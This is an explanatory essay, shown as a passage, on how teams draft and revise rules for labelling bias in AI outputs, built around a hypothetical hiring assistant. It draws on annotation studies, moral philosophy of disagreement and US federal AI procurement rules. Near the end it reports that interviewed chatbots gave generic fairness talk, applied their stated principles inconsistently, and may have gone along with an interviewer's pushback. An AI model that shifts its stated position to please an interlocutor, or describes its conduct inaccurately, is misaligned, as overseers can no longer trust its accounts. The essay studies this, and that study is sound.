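| Rule | A reply is biased if it states or assumes a stereotype. | A reply is biased if it states or assumes a stereotype. This includes advice that the assistant gives to one group more often than to another, unless the applicant has asked for it or mentioned a need for it. |
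| Example of a biased reply | None | Reply D |
| Example of an unbiased reply | None | Suggesting flexible hours to an applicant who mentions collecting children from school |
| What annotators see | The reply and the conversation | The same, plus how often otherwise identical applicants from other groups get the advice |

The last row gives annotators the fact they lacked. The new rule has its own doubtful cases. For example, if a woman's application says that she runs a parents' group, it may be unclear whether she has mentioned a need for flexible hours. The team can wait until such a reply comes up, or write an example and label it now.

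Longer policies also rely heavily on examples like the two in the table. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company writes the Model Spec, its rules for model behavior. Most examples in the Spec pair a short request with one reply that follows the rules and one that breaks them, and the request is often close to a boundary in the rules. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable reply starts on the plan, while the unacceptable one first raises ethical questions. The company keeps the number of examples small and uses separate tests to cover a wider range of requests.

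### Why criteria change as people judge outputs

It is hard to write the whole policy before labelling because people often do not know what their criteria are until they have seen some outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this problem "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of nine practitioners who graded language models' outputs while building automatic checks for them. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out what those criteria were. They added some criteria after seeing unexpected faults and reinterpreted others to fit what the model tended to produce.

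Drift makes early and late labels hard to compare. Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 replies, 50 of which contain unrequested advice like that in reply D, and starts objecting to such advice after the first 400 replies. About 20 of the replies with advice will pass and about 30 will fail, even though the annotator was careful throughout. This is a good reason to relabel old cases after every change to the rule. Drift also complicates the check in which annotators label a reply twice. A changed label may reflect a new criterion instead of a slip, so the team has to ask the annotator which it was.

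Some drift is an improvement, because the annotator has noticed something that matters. But annotators could also grow used to a fault they see fifty times a day. A team can check for this by mixing a few early cases into later batches and seeing whether annotators now judge them more leniently, even though nobody decided to change the standard.

The philosopher John Rawls described this kind of back-and-forth in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In his method, called reflective equilibrium, a person compares general principles with judgements about particular cases and revises whichever seems less secure until the two fit together. Kuo, Seering and colleagues apply the idea in *Botender* (2026) to groups that write instructions for AI systems. They point out that the most useful cases are often those where people's judgements conflict with the current principles or with one another.

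In the example of reply D, the wheelchair case changed the rule. A rule can also change someone's view of a case. Suppose the client had seen nothing wrong when the assistant told men about well-paid night shifts without being asked. After agreeing to the rule about unrequested advice, the client might decide that the earlier label was a mistake. Or the client might stand by the label, and the team would then have to reconsider the rule.

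Rawls suggested setting aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset, or when they stand to gain from the answer. A bias team can't set aside its disputed cases, because the policy is meant to settle them, but it can treat its firmest judgements as fixed points. A rule that counts reply A, the claim that women make poor engineers, as unbiased is wrong even if it handles reply D well.

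### Does discussing cases produce better rules?

A team could also argue about the wording directly and mention cases only when somebody thinks of one. In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared this with a more structured use of cases. They built a website where members of a group write policies and attach cases to them. Whether the current policy would allow a case and whether the group should allow it are separate questions. Members vote on the second question and give their reasons, and they see other people's votes only after casting their own.

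The site compares the answers. If the policy allows something that most people would forbid, the site warns that the policy may need editing. If the policy is ambiguous but most people agree on the right result, it prompts users to clarify the wording. If most people are unsure, it shows no warning, because the group should discuss the case before editing the policy. This helps users see whether they disagree about the wording or about the case itself.

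The researchers tested the site in two university classes, each taught by one of them. The students wrote rules about using generative AI in their coursework, so the study was not about bias. The researchers randomly divided each class between the full site and a version without the case features or the built-in AI assistants. Students with the reduced version could still bring up cases in discussion. Both groups started from the same three policies, worked on them over three days and then voted on the results.

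| | Class 1, without cases | Class 1, with cases | Class 2, without cases | Class 2, with cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Policies written | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Policies with majority support | 7 (23%) | 14 (74%) | 7 (37%) | 8 (73%) |
| Average entropy of the votes | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

A policy had "majority support" only if votes in favour exceeded votes against by more than half the number of students. In a group of 20 who all voted, that meant at least 16 votes in favour. The lower entropy means that votes were less evenly divided, whether most students supported a policy or opposed it.

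The percentages make the difference in the second class look larger than it was. The two groups wrote almost the same number of well-supported policies, eight and seven, but the group without cases also wrote 12 that failed, while the group with cases wrote three. In the first class, the students who used cases wrote twice as many well-supported policies as the others and far fewer that failed.

In Kuo and colleagues' study, students who used cases also found it easier to understand why people agreed or disagreed (p < 0.01). Thinking about particular cases prompted 58% of edits and new policies on the full site and 53% on the reduced one. The gap was larger for cases that other people had shared, which prompted 32% of the changes on the full site and 19% on the reduced one.

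One policy allowed students to brainstorm with AI if the ideas "ultimately come from students themselves". A student added a case that seemed acceptable but that this wording would forbid. Other students agreed, the warning appeared, and somebody revised the policy, which later won majority support. The AI assistants probably contributed little to the overall result, since the 32 students with access used them only 26 times in three days.

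The study had only four groups, though, and one persuasive student could have influenced all of a group's policies. The students were also voting on rules they had written themselves. Students from outside the classes rated the policies too, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions. Some of these raters found the case-based policies clearer about which uses were acceptable, while others found them less concise and harder to keep track of. One instructor thought the case-based policies were much better, and the other found them more nuanced but repetitive. Both instructors had to combine and tidy the students' policies before using them.

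A hiring team that adds a clause after every dispute could end up with the same problem. Kuo and colleagues suggest publishing short policies together with the cases that illustrate them, which would keep the detail available without putting all of it into the rule. The study did not test whether two people who read the finished policies would apply them to a new case in the same way, which matters a great deal for labelling.

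The method also depends on having good cases, and people tend to think only of the one in front of them. *Botender*, by some of the same researchers, describes a system for designing chatbots in online communities. When a member proposes a new instruction for the chatbot, the system generates situations the member may not have considered and shows how the chatbot would respond. In an online experiment, participants thought these situations revealed more ways to improve the chatbot than ordinary test cases did, and were more likely to bring out differences of opinion. Six communities on the chat platform Discord then used the system for five days to adapt chatbots to their needs. The hiring team could ask a language model for similar cases, such as applicants who mention a pregnancy, a prison sentence or a religious holiday, but the annotators would still have to decide how the assistant should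 respond to each.

### Negotiating when people want different things

Discussion works well for reply D because everyone turns out to want the same result. *EARN Fairness* gives an example of discussion among people who want different results. After the 18 participants had chosen their preferred fairness measures for a credit-rating system, the researchers put them into three teams of six, deliberately mixing people with different preferences, though one person missed the team session. Each team had to agree unanimously on how to measure fairness, and the researchers stayed out of the discussion.

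Most of the argument was about two measures. Conditional statistical parity compares groups' success rates among people who are alike in relevant ways, such as having the same kind of job. Counterfactual fairness tests whether one person's result would stay the same if only a protected characteristic, such as gender, were different.

The first team eliminated the less popular measures by majority vote until it was split three to three between these two. It then agreed to use the group measure first and to check individual results if somebody complained. In the second team, each member defended a personal list of three measures, and nobody changed their mind. Voting did not help because the team accepted only unanimous decisions. Defending their positions had made the members more attached to them, and they ended the deadlock only by combining several measures. The third team held a debate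 in which a few people did most of the talking. It also combined the two measures but put the individual one first.

All three teams therefore reached agreement by including something for everyone. This is a reasonable way to settle a negotiation, but it can leave the original objection unresolved. Suppose the hiring team adopted both measures for reply E, comparing men and women with equally long career gaps and checking that changing an applicant's sex left the ranking the same. The assistant could pass both tests and still rank mothers lower, because mothers more often have such gaps. Discussing credit, one participant similarly said that employment and credit history often depend on age, so comparing only people with the same history can hide a disadvantage for the young.

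The second team's experience also suggests changing the usual order of discussion, because people who begin by defending their labels may find it harder to give them up. A team could instead begin by asking what facts would change each person's mind, or by having members explain the opposing view. The study tested neither approach, and with three teams it can't show which style of negotiation works best.

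### Asking a thousand people about a company's rules

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge replies rather than comment on the Model Spec itself. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and explained each ranking.

The company then had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed often on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

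The 80% does not measure agreement with the written rules alone. Many of the rules are open to interpretation, and the ranking model had also learned from human preference data, so it may have agreed with people partly for reasons not in the document. OpenAI acknowledges both problems.

The company tried two methods for turning disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated method, a model read the cases where people and the ranking model differed, suggested new wording, and kept the suggestions that brought the ranking closer to people's choices. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported them. The automated method can handle far more responses, but it missed things. In one conversation, only the researcher inferred that people would want the assistant to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

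The company separated proposals that clarified an existing principle from those that changed one, and sent both kinds through internal review. Reviewers considered risks that a person ranking a single reply might not think about, such as whether a looser rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. The company adopted some proposals, postponed some, and rejected others.

Published sources give little detail about which changes came from the public. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the revised Model Spec of September 12, 2025, and credit the exercise with "several other improvements" without itemising them. Two summaries of the announcement, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and one from LLMBase, describe a change to the rule on political content for a broad audience. According to LLMBase, OpenAI did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or political content tailored to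 particular people. OpenAI therefore made some changes on the most contested subjects and refused others. It did not ask the participants afterwards whether its proposals reflected what they had meant.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) presents a dataset of the reasons behind the rankings. Participants rated six ready-made criteria for each request from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. After cleaning, the data contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. The researchers also produced a shorter version with at most four criteria per request, choosing criteria that people rated highly and that did not conflict with each other.

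In one request, similar to the hiring example, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Under one criterion in the full list, the reply should state a clear moral objection. Under another, it should keep a neutral tone without scolding. The short list includes neither. Under its criteria, the assistant should warn of the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women in leadership and avoid encouraging job adverts aimed only at men. A policy based on the short list would be easier to apply, but its readers would not learn that people had disagreed about whether to condemn the manager. A team writing a bias policy therefore has a reason to keep the full list of comments next to the finished rule.

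OpenAI updated the Model Spec again on August 18, 2026, to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The update is relevant to the disputes over pseudoscience, but OpenAI does not attribute it to the survey. In March 2026, the company wrote that any employee can propose changes and that people from many departments approve them. It was pleasantly surprised by how often these people reach real consensus, especially once they have written down the trade-offs precisely enough to make the disagreement concrete. OpenAI gives no figures for this, but its impression fits the experience of the students who argued over cases.

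### What higher agreement proves

After a revision, a team will naturally check whether its annotators agree more than before. Agreement will nearly always rise if the same people label the same cases again. In *BiasTrace*, for example, two authors labelled 12 samples of language models' reasoning, refined their definitions and examples, and then labelled the same 12 samples again.

| What the annotators looked for | Kappa before | Kappa after |
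|---|---|---|
| The model acknowledges that it may be biased | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| The model uses outside knowledge of the topic | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| The model reflects on the purpose of the question | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| "Unresolved" | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| The model overthinks | 0.40 | 0.82 |

With so few samples, changing a few labels can raise kappa sharply. Suppose one annotator finds an acknowledgement of bias in three of the 12 samples and the other in two, with only one sample in common. They disagree about three samples, and kappa is exactly 0.25. Resolving those three disagreements would raise it to 1.00.

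Even 12 agreements on new samples would be limited evidence, because two people who disagree about one sample in five would still agree on 12 in a row about 7% of the time. These samples were not new, so the authors may have remembered what they had decided about each one.

The authors then independently labelled 100 samples and describe their agreement as strong, which is better evidence than the second round of the pilot. But the same two people had refined the definitions, so they may have shared an understanding that they hadn't written down. When they gave the task to a language model, its labels for "unresolved" matched the human ones with a kappa of only 0.07, and they dropped the category. The model may simply have been bad at recognising that category, since it reached 0.84 on another. The definition may also have worked for the authors because they already knew what they meant by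 it.

Agreement can therefore rise because the rule is better, because annotators remember the answers, or because they have learned to label as their colleagues do. The last can happen without any pressure. People who spend an afternoon discussing 20 replies will pick up each other's habits, and some may also stop raising an objection after the group has rejected it three times. A team can pay for weeks of such training and not discover that its policy is unclear until the annotators leave.

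To tell these explanations apart, the team needs new cases and new annotators. It should choose cases that bear on the amended rule, because most replies in a random sample would be undisputed under either version. It can randomly give some new annotators the old rule and the others the new one, and have them all label the same cases without discussion. The original team labels these cases too. The results might look like this.

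| Who labels the fresh cases | Rule they use | Pairs of labels that agree |
|---|---|---|
| New annotators | Old | 64% |
| New annotators | New | 78% |
| Original team | New | 90% |

In this invented example, the new wording accounts for a rise of 14 percentage points, since nothing else differs systematically between the two groups of new annotators. The original team's further 12 points must come from something other than the text, such as their discussions or their similar backgrounds. The team could ask the new annotators to explain the labels that differ from its own, find out what it knew that they did not, and add that to the policy. With one pair of annotators for each version of the rule, the team would need roughly 160 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 64% and 78%. A small team could use fewer cases and more annotators, or accept a rougher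 answer.

Few studies come close to this design. Chen and Zhang's guidelines reduced disagreement among people who had not taken part in the discussions, which is good evidence that the wording itself helped, but the items were the same ones the earlier groups had discussed. Hitzig and colleagues tested their criteria with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones, and wrote new replies for 140 of the requests. In both groups, people preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the criteria carried over only modestly to people who had not written them. Each list of criteria belongs to a single request, so the test had to reuse the same requests and can't show whether a general rule would work in a new situation.

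A rule can pass all these tests and still be bad. If the hiring team decided that a reply is biased only when it contains a slur, new annotators would agree almost perfectly on fresh cases, but they would label all six replies unbiased, even reply A. The team should therefore check every revision of the rule against the judgements it is most sure of and show the results to people the replies affect.

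The team should also keep asking annotators the two questions that the students answered separately: what does the policy require, and what should it require? Annotators who have only learned to conform will agree on the first question but still disagree on the second. For example, the developer might label reply D as biased every time under the new rule and still think the advice harms nobody, so the clear wording would not have resolved the disagreement about values.

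## If disagreement remains, is anyone mistaken, and who should decide?

Suppose the hiring assistant sometimes volunteers reply F, the true statement that 80% of applicants are men, when somebody asks about an engineering job. All five annotators understand the reply and accept the figure, and an afternoon of discussion hasn't changed anyone's label. The user thinks the reply is biased because it hints to women that they wouldn't fit in. The other four think a relevant fact can't be biased. The team still has to decide whether the assistant may volunteer the figure.

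Who should decide depends partly on the kind of disagreement. One side may be wrong. The two sides may mean different things by "biased", or people may never stop arguing about what the word covers. It is also possible that neither side is mistaken.

### Four explanations of the dispute over reply F

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes. If they are right, there is a fact about whether reply F treats women unfairly, and either the user or the other four are wrong, though the vote doesn't show which. Realism fits the way people argue about bias. They give reasons, and someone who changes their mind usually admits they were wrong, unlike someone who stops liking a food.

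The philosopher J. L. Mackie objected in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that moral opinions tend to follow ways of life, so people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. He thought this explained moral disagreement better than the idea that some people perceive moral facts poorly. Realists answer that many moral disputes come from disagreements about ordinary facts, as the survey about bail decisions suggested. But the hiring team already agrees on the facts about F. Even if there is also a moral fact, no control item could show who is right about it.

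Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, describes disputes in which people agree on the relevant facts and disagree only about the language for describing them. In William James's famous example, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. People who agree about where both of them went can still disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if that means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing its front, side and back.

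To test for a verbal dispute, Chalmers suggests banning the disputed word and seeing whether anything is left to argue about. Without "biased", the user might say that the figure could put some women off applying, and the developer might say that it is accurate and relevant. If each accepts the other's statement and both are content, the team can replace "biased" with two labels, "inaccurate" and "discouraging". *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (2020) explains that calling a dispute verbal is appealing because, if that is correct, the right thing to do is declare it over.

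The user and the developer would probably keep arguing, though, because they also disagree about whether the assistant *should* volunteer the figure. Banning the word "should" wouldn't settle this, since they would only replace it with "ought". Chalmers thinks some concepts are so basic that nobody can restate a dispute about them in simpler terms. In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, he accepts more philosophical disputes as substantive than the philosopher Rudolf Carnap did.

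A dispute can be worth having even if it is only about a word. If the team blocks every reply it labels "biased", the meaning of the word determines what applicants read. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013) use the term "metalinguistic negotiation" for an argument over how people ought to use a word. The user and the developer could each know exactly what the other means by "biased" and still have good reason to argue over which meaning the policy should use.

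W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) offers an explanation of why such arguments can last so long. Gallie had in mind concepts such as art, democracy and social justice. Each describes something people value, has several parts that they can rank differently, and stays open to revision as circumstances change. People who use such a concept also know that others dispute their use of it. Fairness seems to be a concept of this kind. The user gives most weight to a reply's effect on who applies, the developer gives most weight to its accuracy, and both can defend their ranking.

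Gallie argued that the rivals share a concept, and not just a word, because they all look back to an original example whose authority they accept, and their competition plausibly helps to develop what was good in it. Bias has no such original example. All five annotators object to reply A, the claim that women make poor engineers, but agreeing on an easy case doesn't mean they have inherited a shared tradition. Without a shared original example, it is hard to say why the user and the developer don't have two different concepts, which would make their dispute verbal. A long dispute also isn't necessarily endless, and a team that calls bias "essentially contested" may stop looking for a better rule too soon.

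Max Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) deals with cases in which two people hold opposite beliefs and neither has made a mistake. A disagreement about whether a dish is tasty might be one. A short proof seems to show that such cases are impossible. If F is biased, the developer's belief is false, and if it isn't, the user's is. Believing something false is a mistake, so one of them has made one. Kölbel avoids this result by making truth relative to a perspective, so that people are at fault only when they believe something that is not true from their own perspective.

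The user and the developer could therefore each be right by their own standard. Either could still misapply that standard. For example, if the user did not object to a chatbot telling men that 80% of applicants for a nursing job are women, the user's label on F might not fit their own standard.

But if the user accepts that the developer's view is true from the developer's perspective, it is unclear what they still disagree about. They seem like two people who say "I like it" and "I don't". Relativism is also hard to limit to cases like F, because someone who despises women might label reply A unbiased and make no mistake by their own standard. A relativist can say that some questions have the same answer from every perspective, but must then explain why this is true of A and not of F.

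### How far should disagreement lower anyone's confidence?

David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) describes friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One is confident that each person owes $43, and another, who is just as good at sums, is confident that each owes $45. Christensen argues that both should become much less sure before they check. On the simplest version of this view, someone who is 90% sure that F is biased should move to near 50% after meeting an equally reliable person who is only 10% sure.

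The user disagrees with four such people. If all five were right 70% of the time and made independent mistakes, the chance that the user is right would be the 7% calculated earlier for a lone objection. That figure would be too low if the other four share a blind spot, perhaps because none of them has ever been in a small minority among applicants. The philosopher Thomas Kelly also objects to automatic compromise, because it ignores how well each person has reasoned. Someone who has assessed the evidence correctly need not compromise as much as someone who has assessed it badly, but both sides usually believe their own assessment is correct.

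Identifying an equal is also harder in ethics than in arithmetic. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many related questions. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about nearly all of them, so she has no reason to consider Beth equally reliable. The user and the developer are in a similar position, since they gave opposite labels to C, D and E as well as F. But if each counts those labels against the other, neither will ever have to listen to the other. Christensen would have them judge each other's reliability on grounds that don't depend on the dispute. They both labelled the clear cases A and B correctly, which is at least some evidence that each is worth listening to.

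All this matters most if there is a fact to get wrong. If the dispute is verbal, the user can keep the same confidence that F is discouraging while accepting that it is accurate. If Kölbel is right, the developer's disagreement gives the user a reason to check for a mistake, but not to adopt the developer's standard. Lower confidence doesn't settle the team's decision, because someone who is 50% sure about F must still decide whether to let the assistant volunteer it.

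### Four grounds for authority

Each explanation of the dispute supports a different kind of authority.

| If the dispute is about | A good claim to decide belongs to | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A moral fact | The people most likely to judge it correctly | Nobody has an answer key to identify them |
| The meaning of "biased" | Whoever owns the policy and must keep it usable | The choice of meaning affects other people |
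| A contested concept | The people affected, through a process that stays open | The team needs an answer this week |
| Standards that are not mistaken | A procedure that all sides can accept as fair | People may disagree about the procedure too |

If someone is mistaken, expertise is the obvious basis for authority. Fleisig and colleagues describe a spectrum of labelling practices from "democratic" to "expert-driven". For instance, only people with medical training should label medical questions, while every member of a community should have a say in its norms. The researchers count lived experience as expertise, so a woman who has applied to mostly male companies may be an expert on how reply F comes across. They want teams to choose a point on the spectrum openly, because people can contest a stated choice more easily than an unstated default to majority vote.

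But being right is not enough to give someone the right to decide for others. As David Estlund puts it in *Democratic Authority* (2008), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A woman whom the assistant discourages from applying for a job has a claim to a say in the decision because the reply affects her, even if she can't explain what is wrong with it. Unlike expertise, this claim can't be passed on to the developer. If the developer interviews her, they may come to understand the problem as well as she does, but they still won't be the one who misses out on the job.

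The client has a claim to decide because it pays for the assistant and will have to answer to applicants, and perhaps a court, if the assistant treats them unfairly. That is a good reason to let the client choose among defensible policies. But a narrow definition of bias also saves the client money, so its claim to decide which policies are defensible is weaker.

A fair procedure doesn't have to establish who is right. Fleisig and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Edenberg and Wood, who observe that people in free societies always disagree about important values but still "find fair terms of social cooperation without requiring everyone to agree." For the hiring team, fair terms might include hearing the user's reasons before the vote, agreeing in advance who votes, and letting applicants appeal.

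### More say for the people an output describes

*When the Majority Is Wrong* (2023), by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, argues for listening more closely to the group that a statement targets, which a majority can easily outvote. The researchers built a model that predicts individual annotators' ratings of a text, identifies the group it targets, and uses both to estimate how members of that group would rate it.

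The same research gives a reason not to choose people by demographic group alone. Fleisig and colleagues report that race was an important factor in predicting disagreement about hate speech, but gender and education were not. People's use of social media and their opinions about toxic content online helped a great deal with prediction. For reply F, women who have looked for engineering jobs may have more to contribute than women in general.

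A team could give such people extra votes, as in the earlier weighted-voting example, or a veto. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young defended vetoes in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), but only for oppressed groups and only over policies that affect them directly, such as reproductive rights for women. A veto suits cases where the harm falls mainly on one group and avoiding it places little burden on others. Others lose almost nothing when a reply leaves out an unrequested statistic, so F is a good candidate for a veto.

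Vetoes from several groups add up, though. If five groups each independently blocked 5% of replies, together they would block about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). A team could limit this by letting each group veto rules rather than single outputs, or by having a veto trigger a second review instead of a ban.

Giving a group more say also gives its members more work. If women make up 20% of a pool of annotators but half of every panel, each woman has to label four times as many replies as each man. Fleisig and colleagues warn that collecting opinions from minoritised groups can unduly burden them, especially if the system doesn't serve them any better afterwards. Detailed records of who said what also threaten the privacy of people in small groups. Paying these annotators properly and asking them only about cases where their knowledge matters would reduce the burden but not remove it.

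It is also unclear who speaks for a group. In the study of reclaimed slurs, members of the same communities agreed little better than chance. Some women might find reply F off-putting, while others would want to know the figure before applying and would resent a company that hid it for their own good. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò argues in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020) that members of a disadvantaged group who reach the room where people make decisions are often unlike those who don't. A woman on the client's management team has already got past the barrier that the user is worried about. The hiring team should therefore consult several women, report how they disagree, and avoid treating any one of them as speaking for the rest.

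### A named decider, separate policies or a decision that expires

Having a named person decide is the quickest arrangement. The client could let its head of recruitment settle cases like F and give written reasons, so applicants would know who is responsible. This arrangement also allows decisions that go against popular opinion, as when OpenAI turned down some of the public's preferences for its models. But a head of recruitment whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly has a personal stake in the decision, so at least one other person should be able to reopen it.

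If neither side is mistaken, the team might not need one answer. The assistant could show the 80% figure to recruiters planning where to advertise and leave it out of conversations with applicants. Each client could also choose its own policy. This works less well if F wrongs women, since it would then wrong them at every company that allowed it. Separate policies also don't help with reply E, since all applicants for a job share one ranking.

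Each applicant could even have a personal policy. Fleisig and colleagues doubt that personalisation would settle disputes, because the team would then have to decide when to personalise. A system that adapts to its users can also support misinformation they already believe. Fleisig and colleagues would rather look for replies that satisfy several preferences at once. For example, if women and men who apply to this company are equally likely to get an offer, the assistant could give that fact alongside the 80%. This might satisfy the user without the developer thinking that anything had been hidden.

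When no such reply exists, the team can decide and record the losing argument. Fleisig and colleagues draw here on Bowker and Star, who recommend in their work on classification that a retrievable record of the classifiers' views be kept so that later users can change the system. An invented entry for reply F might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Give the figure only to applicants who ask about other applicants |
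| Decided by | The client's head of recruitment, after hearing all five annotators |
| Dissent | The user: the figure will put women off even when they ask |
| Evidence that would reopen the case | Women who see the figure finish fewer applications |
| Expiry | Six months from today, unless the client renews the decision |

An expiry date protects dissenters better than a promise to review, because a busy team can postpone a review, but people who want to keep an expiring decision have to renew it. Six months may still be too short to gather good evidence. If 60% of women normally finish their applications, the team would need about 1,500 women who see the figure and 1,500 who don't to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 55%. A smaller company might have to rely on interviews. And if the same people hold the same vote every six months, the record will do little to reassure the user.

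### Leaving the judgement to the assistant

The team could also let the assistant judge each situation instead of writing a fixed rule. Dunivin, Han and Bollenbocher (2026), in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, call this bias negotiation. They think efforts to remove bias have taught AI systems to ignore people's identities even when these matter, for example when a girl shows signs of autism that clinicians tend to miss. In their view, a system should instead consider which identities might be relevant, explain what it is taking into account, ask for missing information, admit uncertainty and invite correction. For reply F, the assistant might ask an applicant what they want to know about the workplace before deciding whether the figure would help.

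Dunivin and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, has the social knowledge this would require. They gave it angry one-star reviews of doctors and asked whether a woman or a man had written each one. They inferred the correct answers from first names. With a neutral prompt, the model answered "woman" for more than 90% of the reviews and was right 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they told it to consider emotion and style, accuracy rose to 62%. In the 79 cases where it cited emotion or style as evidence, accuracy was 70%.

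The model had therefore learned some real patterns in how women and men write. But it was wrong in about three in ten of those 79 cases, and the test doesn't show that it uses such patterns only when it should. Most of the team would worry about a hiring assistant that guessed applicants' sex from their prose and adjusted its replies.

The researchers also interviewed five chatbots in November 2024. The chatbots spoke fluently about treating group differences as tendencies and balancing the uses of social knowledge against its harms, but they avoided hard trade-offs, applied principles inconsistently and fell back on what the researchers call generic "fairness talk". Claude 3 Opus first rejected paying attention to people's social groups, then accepted a version of it after the interviewer pushed back. It may have reasoned its way to a better view or just gone along with the interviewer.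 Newer models may do better, but interviews would not establish that, because they record how a chatbot describes its conduct, not how it treats applicants.

Even a very capable assistant would not settle who should decide, because someone has to train it, write its instructions and judge whether it negotiated well. If it gave the 80% figure to men more often than to women because it predicted that women would find it discouraging, the team would have to decide whether that was tact or unequal treatment. Dunivin and colleagues accept that fixed tests alone can't settle this, and propose scoring both a system's answer and how it gathers information and revises its view.

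### When the client decides: US federal purchasing

The US government is a large enough client to impose its own idea of bias on AI companies. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

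The order defines four terms, including "agency" and "LLM", but not "bias" or "ideological", and relies on examples instead. One is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in images, which people with very different politics could agree was inaccurate. Others are more contested. For example, the order describes DEI as including the suppression of facts about race or sex, but also the incorporation of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

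If a federal agency bought the hiring assistant, the order would favour the developer's side over reply F. A rule that withheld the 80% figure to avoid discouraging women could count as suppressing a fact about sex. If the assistant volunteered that unconscious bias might partly explain the figure, it could breach the neutrality principle. Yet if an applicant asked why so few women apply, an honest answer might have to mention research on bias in hiring. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation similarly warns in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) that the order may suppress references to systemic racism and racial disparities. The think tank Brookings asks what freedom from ideological dogmas means in practice.

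The White House budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* repeats both principles but leaves out "such as DEI". Sellers must supply documents explaining how the model works and how people should use it, and give users a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as answers to matching prompts on political topics. Agencies must make relevant requirements a condition of payment, so a seller that refuses to correct a breach can lose the contract.

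The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then spent most of 2026 revising its own contract clause. JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* describes an early version that named diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma. The law firm Venable (2026) reports that the June draft banned contractors from intentionally embedding ideological judgements through their choice of training data, fine-tuning or system prompts.

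The milder final version drops that ban and asks for "reasonable efforts" to make models respond accurately and objectively, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). But the government may still test a model for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and may suspend the model's use at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and the law firm Wiley expects formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*).

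The milder wording came after two rounds of public comment, so a fair procedure can restrain even a powerful client. In Will's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change and called the earlier requirement unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was less reassured, because "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an administration could still use the clause to press companies politically, though with less latitude than before.

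Other agencies still use the original principles. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon gave its buyers contract templates for both on October 20, 2026. Compliance is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risks of a particular purchase. A company could therefore sell the same model to two agencies and face different contract language about neutrality.

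A government, like any client, is entitled to decide what it buys, and voters can replace it. But someone applying for benefits or a federal job can't choose a different government, and may have to accept the effects of an output from a system they never used. The budget office's memo requires agencies to let their own users report outputs that break the principles, but it doesn't require the same for people who are only affected by those outputs. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless the office's director extends it, while the executive order behind it has no expiry date.
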